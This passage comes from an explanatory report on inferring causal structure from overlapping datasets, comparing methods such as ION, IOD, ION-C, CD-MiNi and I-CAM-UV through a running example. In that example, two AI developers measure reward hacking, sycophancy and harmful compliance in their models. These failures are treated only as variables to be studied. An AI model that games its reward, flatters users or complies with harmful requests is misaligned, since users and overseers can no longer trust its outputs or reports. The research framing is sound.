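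More recent methods make a different assumption. Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026), in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence*, start from conditional independence and then shift the result towards combinations that a cost function rates as compatible. This improved predictions on two real datasets. A and B could do the same, but they would have to decide which combinations of reward hacking and sycophancy count as compatible, which is close to what they want to find out. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) makes a similar objection about overlapping medical studies, that filling in the missing values correctly requires already knowing the causal process.

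### When filling in works

Filled-in scores can still be useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly of ability. Scores were available for 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. They assumed that two numbers per model, plus an average level for each model and benchmark, were enough to predict the rest. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. A developer could well use such a prediction to decide whether an expensive test is worth running.

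Their check compares predicted and actual scores one cell at a time, so it doesn't directly test the relation between two benchmarks that were never run on the same model. Accurate prediction does still limit what that relation could be. In the parts of the table without blanks, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. If the shared tests captured both factors and explained 90% of the variation in each unshared test, the unknown correlation would be within about 0.10 of the value that conditional independence gives.

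Safety tests are less uniform. For the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%. The corresponding margins would be roughly 0.53 and 0.23. To get even the 0.23 margin, the developers would need shared tests that cover all three factors.

A single scale can also get the direction of the relationship between two tests wrong. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compare models that have taken different tests by giving each model one capability number, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If higher capability improved every score and nothing else linked the tests, no two tests could be negatively correlated. Yet Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56 between TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and AHB, which tests refusal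 of harmful requests. A developer who used a single scale to predict one score from the other would expect models that refuse more to be more truthful, but they tended to be less truthful.

### Structural EM

Structural EM, which Tillman and colleagues tested on stacked tables, is meant to let the data correct an initial assumption so that the analyst doesn't have to commit to one. It starts with a guessed causal graph, uses the graph to fill in the missing values, searches the filled table for a better graph, and repeats until the graph stops changing.

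For each of their simulated four-variable systems, Tillman and colleagues created two tables with at least one variable in common. Each table had two or three variables and between 50 and 2,500 rows. They ran Structural EM from five random starting graphs and kept the result with the best score. The resulting graphs were always complete or almost complete, so they missed hardly any true connections but contained more false ones than the graphs from any other method they compared. For S, R, Y and F, a complete graph connects all six pairs of variables, while the true graph connects three. A complete graph contains no screening off, so A and B could not use it to rule out any direct connection.

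Tillman and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that Structural EM searches by small improvements, so it can get stuck at a graph that is better than its neighbours but not the best. The second is that it requires values to be missing at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends only on the observed data, but in stacked tables the missing values form large blocks.

The second explanation seems incomplete. In the simulation, the blanks depended only on which table a row came from, not on the missing values, and Rässler treats separate random samples like these as missing at random. The bigger problem is probably that the blocks leave some pairs of variables with no joint observations. D'Orazio and colleagues show that every world compatible with the two tables then fits the data equally well, and they call this set of worlds a likelihood ridge. A method that keeps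 improving the fit can reach the ridge, but the data provide no basis for choosing among the worlds on it.

That doesn't explain why Structural EM drew too many arrows rather than too few. The starting graphs may be partly responsible, since they were random chains that linked the variables. The first round of filling in missing values would have built those links into the table, and the links could then have counted as evidence in later rounds. More rows would not help, because they would also add more filled-in values.

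In the same paper, Tillman and colleagues proposed an alternative called ION, which leaves the blanks empty and looks for all causal graphs compatible with both tables.

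## How can independences found in separate datasets constrain one causal graph?

The correlations in A's and B's tables left the relation between reward hacking and sycophancy almost entirely open. But the same tables also contain independences. In A's table, reward hacking (R) screens off reinforcement learning (S) from harmful compliance (F), and in B's table sycophancy (Y) does the same:

```
A's table:  r_SR × r_RF = 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.28 = r_SF
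B's table:  r_SY × r_YF = 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 = r_SF
```

In *Towards Integrative Causal Analysis of Heterogeneous Data Sets and Studies*, Tsamardinos, Triantafillou and Lagani (2012) present this pattern as the simplest case they could find in which two datasets give a testable prediction about variables never measured together. R and Y must be related if faithfulness holds and A's and B's models come from the same causal system.

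### Two screens

The proof uses paths, which are series of edges that join two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path may run through hidden variables, and it is open if it contains no collider. Two variables can be related only if an open path joins them, and holding a variable fixed closes every open path that runs through it.

1. S and F are related, so at least one open path joins them.
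2. In A's table, S and F are unrelated among models with the same R. By faithfulness, holding R fixed must close every open path between S and F, so all of these paths run through R.
3. By the same reasoning, B's table implies that all of them run through Y.
4. Any open path from S to F therefore runs through both R and Y. The stretch between R and Y contains no collider, so it is an open path too, and by faithfulness R and Y are related.

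S and F are the ends of the path, so neither lies between R and Y. Holding S and F fixed therefore doesn't block the path between R and Y, and R and Y stay related. For these two tables, faithfulness rules out the assumption in statistical matching that R and Y are independent given S and F.

The proof doesn't determine whether the path from S reaches R or Y first. Tsamardinos and colleagues list 14 graphs that fit both tables, seven for each order. All 14 are chains without colliders, but they differ in the directions of their arrows and in whether a hidden common cause replaces one of the arrows.

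Training comes before testing, so no test result can cause S. That leaves four graphs:

```
S → R → Y → F        S ↔ R → Y → F
S → Y → R → F        S ↔ Y → R → F
```

In the top row, the edge between S and R must have an arrowhead at R, because R can't cause S. R is not a collider, so the next edge must point away from R, and the same reasoning applies at Y. In the graphs on the right, a hidden factor influences both the amount of reinforcement learning and the first failure in the chain. If the developers chose S independently of everything else that affects the failures, only the two graphs on the left remain.

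In all four graphs, reward hacking and sycophancy both cause harmful compliance. A and B can therefore expect a targeted reduction in either to reduce harmful compliance too. They still don't know whether removing reward hacking would reduce sycophancy, because that depends on the causal order of the two.

They can also rule out an undisclosed factor U that raises both reward hacking and sycophancy. If U existed in the chain S → R → Y → F, R would be a collider between S and U, so S and U would be related among models with the same R. Since U affects F through Y, S and F would also be related among those models, and A would not have found that R screens off S from F. For the other order, B's screening-off result rules out U in the same way.

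All of this depends on faithfulness. The limits on the correlation between R and Y were −0.04 and 0.98, which include zero, and it is possible to construct a system with zero correlation that reproduces both tables. With every variable on a standard scale, one such system is:

```
R =  0.50·S                     + noise
Y =  0.53·S − 0.27·R            + noise
F = −0.47·S + 0.80·R + 0.89·Y   + noise
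```

Here reinforcement learning raises both failures, but reward hacking lowers sycophancy by just enough to leave the two failures uncorrelated. The direct effect of S on F is also exactly the size needed to produce both screens. Without it, S and F would correlate at about 0.44 among A's models with the same R.

If refusal training cancelled the effect of reinforcement learning on harmful compliance, S and F would tend to be unrelated overall. The proof would then fail at its first step, so it would give no prediction for A and B rather than a wrong one.

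### The prediction on real data

A and B could check the prediction by running both tests on some of the same models. *Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics* (Janzing, Faller and Vankadara, 2023) proposes judging causal graphs in general this way. On this view, a graph is useful if it correctly predicts relations among variables that haven't been observed together, even if nobody can establish whether it is the true graph.

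Tsamardinos and colleagues ran such a check on 20 datasets from fields including forestry, insurance and gene expression. They split the rows of each dataset at random into three parts. For each group of four variables, they ignored one variable in the first part and another in the second, and looked for the two-screen pattern. Where they found it, they predicted that the two ignored variables were related. They then tested this in the third part, which had all four variables, and counted the prediction as correct if the relation was significant at the 5% level.

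| Rule for predicting that R and Y are related | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full testing: check all ten relations and two independences in the pattern | 96% |
| Minimal testing: check four relations and the two independences, and rely on faithfulness for the rest | 69% |
| Transitivity: check only that R and Y are each related to the same shared variable | 55% |
| Random guess | 39% |

The difference between the first two rules measures how far one can trust faithfulness. Full testing also checks relations that faithfulness would imply, such as that S and R remain related among models with the same F. These extra tests usually improved accuracy by less than five percentage points in simulated data that satisfied faithfulness, but they improved it from 49% to 84% in a real breast cancer dataset. Tsamardinos and colleagues conclude that violations of faithfulness are the most likely reason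 for the larger improvement. A and B should therefore run all twelve tests before they rely on the prediction.

Full testing is also conservative, and made no predictions in five of the 20 datasets, four of them about words in texts. The experiment also avoided a problem for A and B, because the three parts of each dataset came from the same source, while A's and B's models may not come from the same causal system.

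### One shared variable

The argument needs two shared variables. Suppose that A and B had only harmful compliance in common, so that A recorded R and F while B recorded Y and F. Each company could find out whether its two variables are related, but it would have no third variable to hold fixed and so could not find a screen. If both pairs turned out to be related, all of these graphs would fit:

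| Graph | Are R and Y related? | Would removing reward hacking reduce sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| R → F ← Y | no | no |
| R → Y → F | yes | yes |
| Y → R → F | yes | no |
| R ← U → Y → F | yes | no |

Timing doesn't help, since R, Y and F are all test results. Janzing and colleagues call the joint distribution in this situation heavily underdetermined.

Medical researchers often have data of this kind. Dhir and Lee (2019), in *Integrating overlapping datasets using bivariate causal discovery*, mention studies that link obesity to low vitamin D and others that link obesity to heart failure. Independence tests on such data can't determine whether vitamin D and heart failure are connected, or in which direction. To address this, Dhir and Lee add assumptions about what causes and effects look like in data.

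It is also not enough for only one company to find a screen. If A found that R screens off S from F, but S and F stayed related among B's models with the same Y, the true graph could be S → R → F with a separate arrow from S to Y. Reward hacking and sycophancy would then be related only because reinforcement learning raises both.

### ION

With four variables, one can work out the surviving graphs by hand. ION (Integration of Overlapping Networks), which Tillman and colleagues introduced in 2008, finds the surviving graphs for any set of overlapping tables. It starts from PAGs that another algorithm, often FCI (Fast Causal Inference), has learned from each table separately. FCI uses tests of independence and allows for hidden common causes.

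| Step | What ION does | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes one PAG from each table | S o–o R o–o F and S o–o Y o–o F |
| 2 | Draws a complete graph over all the variables, with every direction open | six edges |
| 3 | Removes each edge that is missing between two variables in an input PAG, and copies any settled arrowheads | S–F goes, five edges remain |
| 4 | Lists the paths that could still connect variables that an input PAG separates | four paths from S to F: through R, through Y, and through both in either order |
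| 5 | Finds every smallest set of changes that blocks these paths | one set removes S–Y and R–F and leaves no collider at R or Y |
| 6 | Discards any result that contradicts an input PAG | a graph that cuts S off from R, for example, contradicts A's table |
| 7 | Tries removing further edges, and keeps each new graph that passes the same check | removing R–Y would make S and F unrelated, so it stays |

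The output is a list of PAGs, in this case two:

```
S o–o R o–o Y o–o F
S o–o Y o–o R o–o F
```

Together, they cover the 14 graphs that Tsamardinos and colleagues found. An analyst can use the fact that training precedes testing by adding it to the input PAGs.

Laying A's graph over B's would have given the wrong answer, because the combined graph would have two routes from S to F, one through R and one through Y. Holding R fixed would leave the route through Y open, which contradicts the independence of S and F given R found in A. Each surviving graph lacks one of the edges from S in the input PAGs. For example, B's table shows an edge between reinforcement learning (S) and sycophancy (Y), but the chain S → R → Y → F has no such edge because reward hacking (R) comes between them.

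Tillman and colleagues proved that ION is sound and complete. Soundness means that every graph in its output agrees with every independence and every relation in the input PAGs. Completeness means that the output includes every graph that agrees with them. If the input PAGs are correct, the output therefore covers the true graph. The list may be long, and the data provide no basis for choosing among its graphs.

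The main drawback is that the number of operations ION needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Even without hidden common causes, four variables can form 543 causal graphs, six can form about 3.8 million, and eight about 784 billion. Tillman and colleagues reduced the work by blocking the shortest paths first and then blocking longer ones only in the graphs that remained, but memory was still a problem in some cases.

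Tillman and colleagues' main test used the same 100 random four-variable systems on which Structural EM had drawn too many edges. For comparison, they ran FCI on samples that contained all four variables. ION added very few false edges. It missed slightly more true edges than FCI, and its results improved more slowly as the samples grew from 50 rows to 2,500. Some arrows still pointed the wrong way in the largest samples. The researchers averaged the errors over every graph in the equivalence class, so even a correct class would have produced some errors.

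Three more experiments used six variables. The first two each used a pair of tables with one or two unshared variables, and the third used three tables. The results were similar to those for four variables.

Tillman and colleagues also tried ION on real measurements of IQ, brain anatomy and other traits in twins. They divided eight variables into two sets of six, as might be used by one team studying brain anatomy and IQ and another studying IQ, sex and genotype. Both sets included IQ, body weight, head circumference and brain volume. From the PAGs for the two sets, ION produced a single PAG, identical to the one FCI found from all eight variables together.

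This is a good result, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the variables were in both sets, whereas two AI developers might share only a handful of tests. The final PAG also contained no edges between variables from different sets, so ION did not have to find a hidden connection like the one between R and Y. Agreement with FCI on the full dataset does not prove that either is right, since nobody knows the true graph.

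### IOD

ION works badly when its input PAGs contradict each other. Suppose that A and B both test whether S and F are related, with a cut-off of 0.05 for the p-value (the probability of a relation at least as strong as the one observed if the variables were independent). A gets 0.04 and concludes that S and F are related. B, whose models are slightly different, gets 0.14 and treats S and F as independent. No graph can satisfy both conclusions, and ION may return nothing. When the contradiction concerns the direction of an arrow, ION ignores the conflicting information, so it returns a longer list of graphs.

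Tillman and Spirtes (2011), in *Learning equivalence classes of acyclic models with latent and selection variables*, point out that such contradictions are to be expected in finite samples. Their algorithm, IOD (Integration of Overlapping Datasets), works from the datasets themselves instead of from finished PAGs. Where several datasets contain the variables for the same test, IOD combines their p-values by Fisher's method and makes one decision for all of them. For two p-values, the combined value is

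```
p = p₁p₂ × (1 − ln(p₁p₂))
  = 0.04 × 0.14 × (1 − ln 0.0056)
  ≈ 0.035
```

S and F therefore count as related in both tables, and the contradiction disappears.

After the tests, IOD tries the combinations of missing edges and colliders that the results don't rule out. It keeps only graphs that have a valid form, agree with all the independences, and connect all the variables that were related. Tillman and Spirtes found that IOD was faster and more accurate than ION and used less memory.

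Pooling helps only with tests that more than one developer can run. A and B can pool the test of whether S and F are related, but only A can test whether R screens off S from F, and only B can test whether Y does. Pooling therefore can't correct an error in either of those two tests. Combining p-values can also miss a relation that a joint analysis of the rows would find. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (Hahn, Zajak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which IOD found no consistent graph for this reason.

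### Constraint solving and the amount of overlap

Another way to speed up the search is to write the problem as a set of logical rules and give it to a general-purpose solver. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) describes experiments in which an early program of this kind, cSAT+, was more efficient than ION. cSAT+ outputs a single summary diagram. For A and B, the diagram has no edge between S and F, and a solid edge between R and Y because every surviving graph has that edge. The other four edges are dashed because each appears in some surviving graphs but not others. The diagram is compact, but it doesn't show, for instance, that no surviving graph joins S to both R and Y.

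*ION-C* (Nair, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) uses a solver to list every graph that satisfies a set of rules. For example, a graph must have no loops, and two variables without an edge between them in an input graph can't have one in the output. One of the paper's examples is A and B's problem. When the two inputs are S → R → F and S → Y → F, the solver returns exactly two graphs, S → R → Y → F and S → Y → R → F.

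ION-C can handle much larger problems than ION. Nair and colleagues ran it on simulated graphs with up to 25 variables, although many of the denser ones exceeded the four-hour time limit. Running times were unpredictable. For one group of 15-variable graphs, half took less than 1.5 seconds and 90% took less than three minutes, but one took more than 3.6 hours.

The amount of overlap between the inputs had the largest effect on the number of solutions. For dense graphs with eight variables, divided between two tables, the results were:

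| Variables in each table | Variables in both tables | Variables in only one table | Median number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 25,648 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 161 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Nair and colleagues derived the inputs directly from the true graphs, so the inputs contained no errors. The 25,648 solutions are therefore an identification problem. Testing more models would not reduce their number, but adding one more shared test to each company's suite could reduce it a great deal. Real developers are probably closer to the first row than to the last, because they have many tests of their own and few in common.

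A long list can still be useful if its graphs mostly agree. In simulations with few edges and 15 variables in two tables, at least 90% of the solutions agreed on 39% of the possible edges when the tables overlapped least and 95% when they overlapped most, counting agreement that an edge is absent. Across all the completed simulations, the conclusions shared by at least 90% of the solutions were correct 99.55% of the time on average.

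Nair and colleagues note that these percentages can be read as probabilities only by someone who considered all the graphs equally likely to begin with. For that person, an edge in 90% of the solutions has a 90% chance of being real. But an AI developer usually has reasons to find some graphs more plausible than others.

An application of ION-C to real data combined two rounds of the European Social Survey. The 2016 round contributed eight questions on welfare, the 2018 round contributed eight on fairness, and eight more questions appeared in both. The application used IOD's pooling method to prevent contradictions, and ION-C returned 2,046 graphs. Of the 64 pairs of questions that never appeared in the same round, only one was directly connected in any graph: whether the government should be responsible for old people's standard of living, and whether the highest earners' pay is fair. This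 connection appeared in 1,984 of the graphs, and exactly half of those had the arrow in each direction.

The result resembles A and B's. The analysis suggests a link between two variables that were never measured together, but does not show which comes first. Nair and colleagues find the link plausible but could not check it because they had no survey in which the same people answered both questions.

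ION-C's solutions also contain only variables that appear in at least one table. If A's table omits a common cause of its variables, B must have recorded it, and vice versa. The solutions therefore cannot include an undisclosed training factor such as U, which neither company recorded. ION and IOD allow for such factors.

### Putting the variables in order

The assumption that training comes before testing is an example of tiered background knowledge. The analyst sorts the variables into tiers by time and rules out arrows from a later tier to an earlier one. For a language model, the first tier might be the choice of training text, the second the amount of reinforcement learning, and the third the results of tests on the finished model.

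In A and B's case, two tiers reduced 14 graphs to four. Timing directly ruled out only arrows from test results to S. The directions of the other arrows followed because the chains contain no colliders. Timing can therefore also settle the directions of arrows between variables in the same tier, such as the arrow into F from whichever failure comes before it.

tIOD, an extension of IOD, uses tiers systematically and still allows for hidden common causes. Its simpler version is sound and complete, like IOD itself. Another version makes fuller use of the order and is sound, so it rules out only graphs that the evidence and the order exclude.

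Tiers can help even when the datasets share only one variable, if that variable is in an early tier. Suppose A and B shared S instead of F, and S was related to reward hacking (R) in A's table and to sycophancy (Y) in B's. Without timing, the graph R → S ← Y would be possible, and R and Y could be unrelated. Timing excludes that graph because S comes before both failures. If no hidden factor influences S, reinforcement learning must cause both failures, and by faithfulness they must be related. A and B would still not know whether either failure affects the other. If hidden factors can influence S, the failures might be unrelated, because one factor might link S to reward hacking and a separate one might link it to sycophancy.

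Tiers don't settle the order of reward hacking and sycophancy when both are measured on finished models. A company could add a tier by testing earlier. If A measured reward hacking partway through training and B measured sycophancy at the end, sycophancy in the finished model could not have caused the earlier reward hacking. That would rule out S → Y → R → F and leave only S → R → Y → F. However, the early reward hacking score would also have to screen off S from F. It might not if the models received much more reinforcement learning after the test, because that training could affect harmful compliance in ways the score didn't capture.

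## What do stronger assumptions about cause and effect add?

Independences left A and B with two possible orders for reward hacking (R) and sycophancy (Y). They can settle the order if they also assume that effects are linear, meaning that each extra unit of a cause changes its effect by the same amount. In a linear chain, the correlation between two variables is the product of the correlations along the edges between them. This gives two ways to calculate the unknown correlation for each order:

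```
If R comes first (S → R → Y → F):
  r_SY = r_SR × r_RY   →   r_RY = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80
  r_RF = r_RY × r_YF   →   r_RY = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80

If Y comes first (S → Y → R → F):
  r_SR = r_SY × r_RY   →   r_RY = 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25
  r_YF = r_RY × r_RF   →   r_RY = 0.70 / 0.56 = 1.25
```

Reward hacking must come before sycophancy in the chain from reinforcement learning (S) to harmful compliance (F). Correlations weaken along a chain because none can exceed 1, and reward hacking correlates more strongly than sycophancy with S and less strongly with F.

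A and B can now expect a targeted reduction in reward hacking to reduce sycophancy as well. Sycophancy would fall by 0.8 standard deviations for each standard deviation that reward hacking falls.

Tsamardinos and colleagues published this argument alongside the two-screen pattern. The argument still depends on assuming faithfulness, because the system with cancelling effects described earlier also fits both tables. The two estimates must be equal whenever both screens hold, so their agreement at 0.80 is not evidence that effects are linear.

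Tsamardinos and colleagues tried the method on ten real datasets and found the pattern in eight. Across those eight, the correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.14 to 0.99. Statistical matching with two shared variables averaged 0.38 over all ten, but the comparison is not quite fair because matching has to make a prediction for every pair.

The raw predictions were usually too large, so the researchers had to correct them. The method makes a prediction only if all the correlations in the pattern are statistically significant, and in a small sample a weak correlation often passes that test only because chance has inflated it. In simulations with 70 rows and a true correlation of 0.20, the measured correlation averaged 0.32 among the samples that passed.

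Linearity can also help when neither company finds a screen. Suppose A and B already know that reinforcement learning raises both failures and that each failure directly raises harmful compliance, but not whether anything else links the failures. *Unifying Causal Models with Trek Rules* (Wang, 2019) shows that they can assume nothing else does, calculate each arrow's strength, and use these strengths to predict the correlation between S and F. For example, if S correlates at 0.5 with R and 0.4 with Y, and F correlates at 0.68 with R and 0.60 with Y, the predicted correlation is about 0.49. If the actual correlation is 0.37, the assumed graph is wrong. The graph could be missing a link between the failures, but a direct arrow from S to F could also cause a mismatch, so A and B need to be sure of the rest of the graph.

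### The direction of cause within a pair

Data on two related variables are sometimes enough to tell which is the cause. Suppose the effect is a curved function of the cause plus independent noise (all other influences on the effect). If an analyst predicts the effect from the cause, the errors have the same spread at every value of the cause. Predicting the cause from the effect usually gives errors whose spread or shape varies with the effect. This asymmetry disappears if the relation is a straight line and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped).

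Dhir and Lee add this kind of evidence to IOD. They assume a method that can correctly identify which of five possibilities holds for any related pair of variables: the two share a common cause, one causes the other (in either direction), or both. Their algorithm discards every graph that conflicts with any of these answers.

In Dhir and Lee's main example, one dataset shows that M causes K. Another shows that M and N share a hidden common cause and that neither causes the other. No dataset contains both K and N, but K can't cause N, because M would then cause N through K. N can't cause K either, because the hidden cause of M and N would then also be a common cause of M and K.

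This method would not determine whether reward hacking or sycophancy comes first. In both possible chains, S causes each failure and each failure causes F, so the method gives the same answer for every pair that A or B can examine. If the companies shared only F, the method would rule out the graph R ← U → Y → F, in which reward hacking doesn't cause harmful compliance, but not the other three graphs listed earlier.

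It does much better when the shared variable lies between the unshared ones, as in the three-variable chain in the top row:

| Data | Shared variables | All variables | Graphs from IOD | Graphs after checking directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain | 1 | 3 | 63 | 1 |
| Random graphs, average of 20 | 2 | 6 | 650.5 | 15.9 |
| Random graphs, average of 20 | 4 | 6 | 230.5 | 1.8 |
| Real protein measurements | 9 | 11 | 61,740 | 3 |

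Dhir and Lee gave the algorithms the true independences and directions for the random graphs, so those rows show how well the algorithms could do with perfect information. With the real protein data, only half of the arrows in the three remaining graphs matched the accepted biology. Dhir and Lee blame this partly on independence tests that treated related proteins as unrelated.

Omitted variables are another problem. Suppose the chain R → Y → F has curved effects and A doesn't record Y. The noise in Y passes through the curve between Y and F, so its influence on F depends on R. The errors in predicting F from R then vary with R, even though R is the cause. Dhir and Lee acknowledge this problem in a footnote and recommend methods that don't assume a particular form for the effects.

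### Linear effects with non-Gaussian noise

*Causal Discovery from Multiple Data Sets with Non-Identical Variable Sets* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that linear effects and non-Gaussian noise can be enough to identify the whole graph. In a linear system, each variable is a weighted sum of independent noise terms. If these terms are non-Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover the weights from a table, but not the order or scale of the noise terms. The analyst then has to match the noise terms in A's table to those in B's.

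Their method, CD-MiNi, does this with two shared variables. Each noise term has a weight in both of them, and the ratio of the two weights serves as a fingerprint. The method works only if different noise terms have different ratios, which is not the case in the running example:

| Source of variation | Weight in S | Weight in F |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning itself | 1 | 0.28 |
| Other influences on reward hacking | 0 | 0.56 |
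| Other influences on sycophancy | 0 | 0.70 |
| Other influences on harmful compliance | 0 | 1 |

The last three sources all have a ratio of zero, because none of them affects S. CD-MiNi therefore can't match them between tables, and its guarantee does not cover A and B. Sharing a different pair of variables from the chain would not help, because all earlier influences in a chain reach later variables through the same bottleneck and so have the same ratio. The bottlenecks also produce the screens that independence methods rely on, so CD-MiNi is probably most useful where there are few screens. In a four-variable example from Huang and colleagues, ION leaves eight PAGs, but the conditions for CD-MiNi give a unique graph.

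A single shared variable can be enough if the noise has the same distribution in every dataset, but that is unlikely when companies train their models differently. Hidden common causes also weaken the result. With four recorded variables and one hidden common cause, up to five graphs can remain possible.

In simulations with 4 to 20 variables, Huang and colleagues found CD-MiNi more accurate than ION and a similar solver-based method in every setting where they could compare them. They also ran it on measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in cells. They scored the resulting graphs by F1, which combines the share of true arrows found with the share of reported arrows that are true, and has a maximum of 1. One version of CD-MiNi scored 0.68 with all the measurements in one table, 0.67 with two tables and 0.65 with three. Splitting the data lowered the score only slightly, though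 the graph was far from perfect even with all the data in one table.

### Curved effects and hidden paths

Suzuki, Kanamori and colleagues (2026), in *I-CAM-UV*, turn the distortion caused by omitted variables into evidence. They assume that each variable is a sum of curved functions of its direct causes, plus independent noise. The curves may differ between datasets as long as the causal graph is the same. An existing algorithm, CAM-UV, analyses each table and looks for signs of two kinds of path through unrecorded variables:

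```
Unobserved causal path:     V → ... → H → W
Unobserved backdoor path:   V ← H1 ← ... → H2 → W
```

In a hidden causal path, V affects W, but the last variable before W, H, is missing from the table. In a hidden backdoor path, something else affects both V and W, and the variables next to them, H1 and H2, are missing. H1 and H2 may be the same variable. CAM-UV marks each pair of recorded variables as joined by an arrow, unconnected, or unresolved because of a hidden path. I-CAM-UV then lists every complete graph whose hidden paths are exactly where CAM-UV found them.

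One of the paper's examples has two tables, one with M, P and Q and the other with N, P and Q. The analysis gives:

| Table | Arrow | Hidden path between |
|---|---|---|
| M, P, Q | M → P | M and Q |
| N, P, Q | N → Q | N and P |

Only N is missing from the top table, so the hidden path between M and Q must be M → N → Q or M ← N → Q. Either way, M and N are directly connected, although no table contains both. An arrow from M to Q is impossible because it would create a hidden path between P and Q in the bottom table, where CAM-UV found none. By the same reasoning, N and P have no arrow between them. The two remaining graphs differ only in the direction of the arrow between M and N.

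For A and B, this approach would also determine the direction. If the effects in the chain are curved, A's table gives an arrow from S to R, and B's table shows a hidden path between S and Y. Since R is the only variable missing from B's table and S causes R, the hidden path must be S → R → Y, so reward hacking comes before sycophancy.

Real data contain errors, so there may be no graph that fits every result. Suzuki and colleagues therefore give each graph an inconsistency cost, which is the number of pairs, summed over all the tables, where the graph and CAM-UV disagree about whether there is a hidden path. In A and B's case, a graph with the arrows S → R, S → Y, Y → R and Y → F has an inconsistency cost of 2, because it has a hidden path between S and R in A's table, where A found none, and lacks one between S and Y in B's table, where B found one. The true chain has an inconsistency cost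 of 0. I-CAM-UV lists all the graphs with the lowest inconsistency cost, and the user can choose to include slightly worse ones.

The researchers tested I-CAM-UV on 100 simulated systems of ten variables, splitting the data from each system into two or three tables of 1,000 rows, each missing three or four variables. It found a larger share of the true arrows than any competing method, including CD-MiNi and a method that filled in the missing values. It also did so for pairs of variables that never appeared in the same table. But it added false arrows too, and its overall F1 score was about the same as that of simply overlaying the CAM-UV graphs. In many cases, even the best graph's cost was between a tenth and a third of the maximum, which Suzuki and colleagues take as a sign that CAM-UV needs to be more accurate.

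A single error by CAM-UV can prevent I-CAM-UV from finding the true graph. In another of the paper's four-variable examples, CAM-UV misses a true arrow between two variables in the same table. I-CAM-UV can add an arrow only where CAM-UV reported a hidden path or where no table contains both variables, so it can't restore the missing one, even if the analyst allows a higher cost. Three wrong graphs have a cost of zero, so the analyst gets no warning. I-CAM-UV also can't remove a false arrow, so adding one by mistake in the CAM-UV step rules out the true graph too.

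The list can also be very long. Suzuki and colleagues split a sociological dataset about fathers and sons into two tables that shared only the son's education. They got 10,483 graphs when they allowed a cost of up to 2. They reduced these to 623 by requiring that the son's income cause nothing else and that the father's education and occupation each affect the son's education. They based these requirements on their judgement of which relations made sense, not on the two tables.

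### Ruling out causal models with a new variable

Even when the causal graph is known, several structural causal models can fit the same data. Such a model specifies how often an outcome follows from its causes and what would have happened in each individual case under other circumstances. Gresele and colleagues study how data on a new variable can rule out some of these models. They call this the structural causal marginal problem.

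In a version of their example with safety tests, developer A adds a data source to a random half of its models, and half of the models in each group fail a safety test. The source might have no effect on any model, or it might change the result for every model, causing failure in half of them and preventing it in the rest. No experiment with the source alone can distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can train exactly the same model both with and without it.

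Developer B doesn't record the data source but does record whether each model had reinforcement learning. In B's data, 60% of models had it, 50% failed, and no model without it failed. Suppose also that A's and B's models come from the same population and that the data source and reinforcement learning are independent. For every 100 models, the possibilities are:

| What a model would do | No effect | Largest possible effect, from A's data | Largest possible effect, from both |
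|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with or without the source | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Fail with or without the source | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Fail only with the source | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Fail only without the source | 0 | 50 | 10 |

Because the 40 models without reinforcement learning always pass, at most ten of the 50 models that pass with the source could fail without it, and at most ten of the 50 that pass without the source could fail with it. The source therefore changes the result for at most 20 models in 100, although A's data alone allowed 100. The account that B's data rule out involves effects that cancel exactly, so faithfulness would also have excluded it, but by assumption rather than evidence.

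Gresele and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases of each of two kinds and found that the additional variable narrowed the range of possible models at least 30% of the time, sometimes by more than half. They also proved that in yes/no problems of this form, a new variable can never rule out the model with the least individual influence. In the example, A and B can't show that the source matters to any model.

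The method starts from a known graph, so A and B can't use it to find out whether reward hacking causes sycophancy. It might help them later with questions about individual models, such as whether a particular failure would have happened without a particular data source.

### Maximum entropy

Another way to choose among the possibilities is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, to avoid adding more structure than the data require. *Bounding probabilities of causation through the causal marginal problem* (2023) applies this to the models that remain in Gresele and colleagues' problem. It also ranks additional datasets by how much they would reduce the entropy, which could help developers decide which results to exchange first.

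For scores like A's and B's, however, maximum entropy amounts to the same assumption as statistical matching and gives the same correlation, 0.47.

*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) discusses a different problem, that ordinary maximum entropy can let information about an effect influence the distribution chosen for its cause. The causal version chooses the distribution of the causes first, then that of their effects. If A and B treated both failures as causes of harmful compliance, they would choose the relation between R and Y before using any data on F. This would give a correlation of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, even further from the true value of 0.80. Maximum entropy gives a single answer by assuming that there are no relations beyond those in the data, but A and B are looking for such a relation.

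### Failure rates

Failure rates don't fit most of these assumptions well. A rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a change that adds ten percentage points to a rate of 40% can't add ten to a rate of 98%. A straight line can therefore at best describe the middle of the range.

Additive curves allow the effect of one cause to level off, but they don't allow it to depend on another cause. Suppose each of two training changes, on its own, would raise a failure rate from 10% to 70%. Together they can't raise it by 120 points, so the effect of one must depend on whether the other is present. Converting rates to log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, may make linear or additive effects more plausible. But a rate of exactly 0%, as with GPT-6 Astra and the planted flag, has no finite log-odds.

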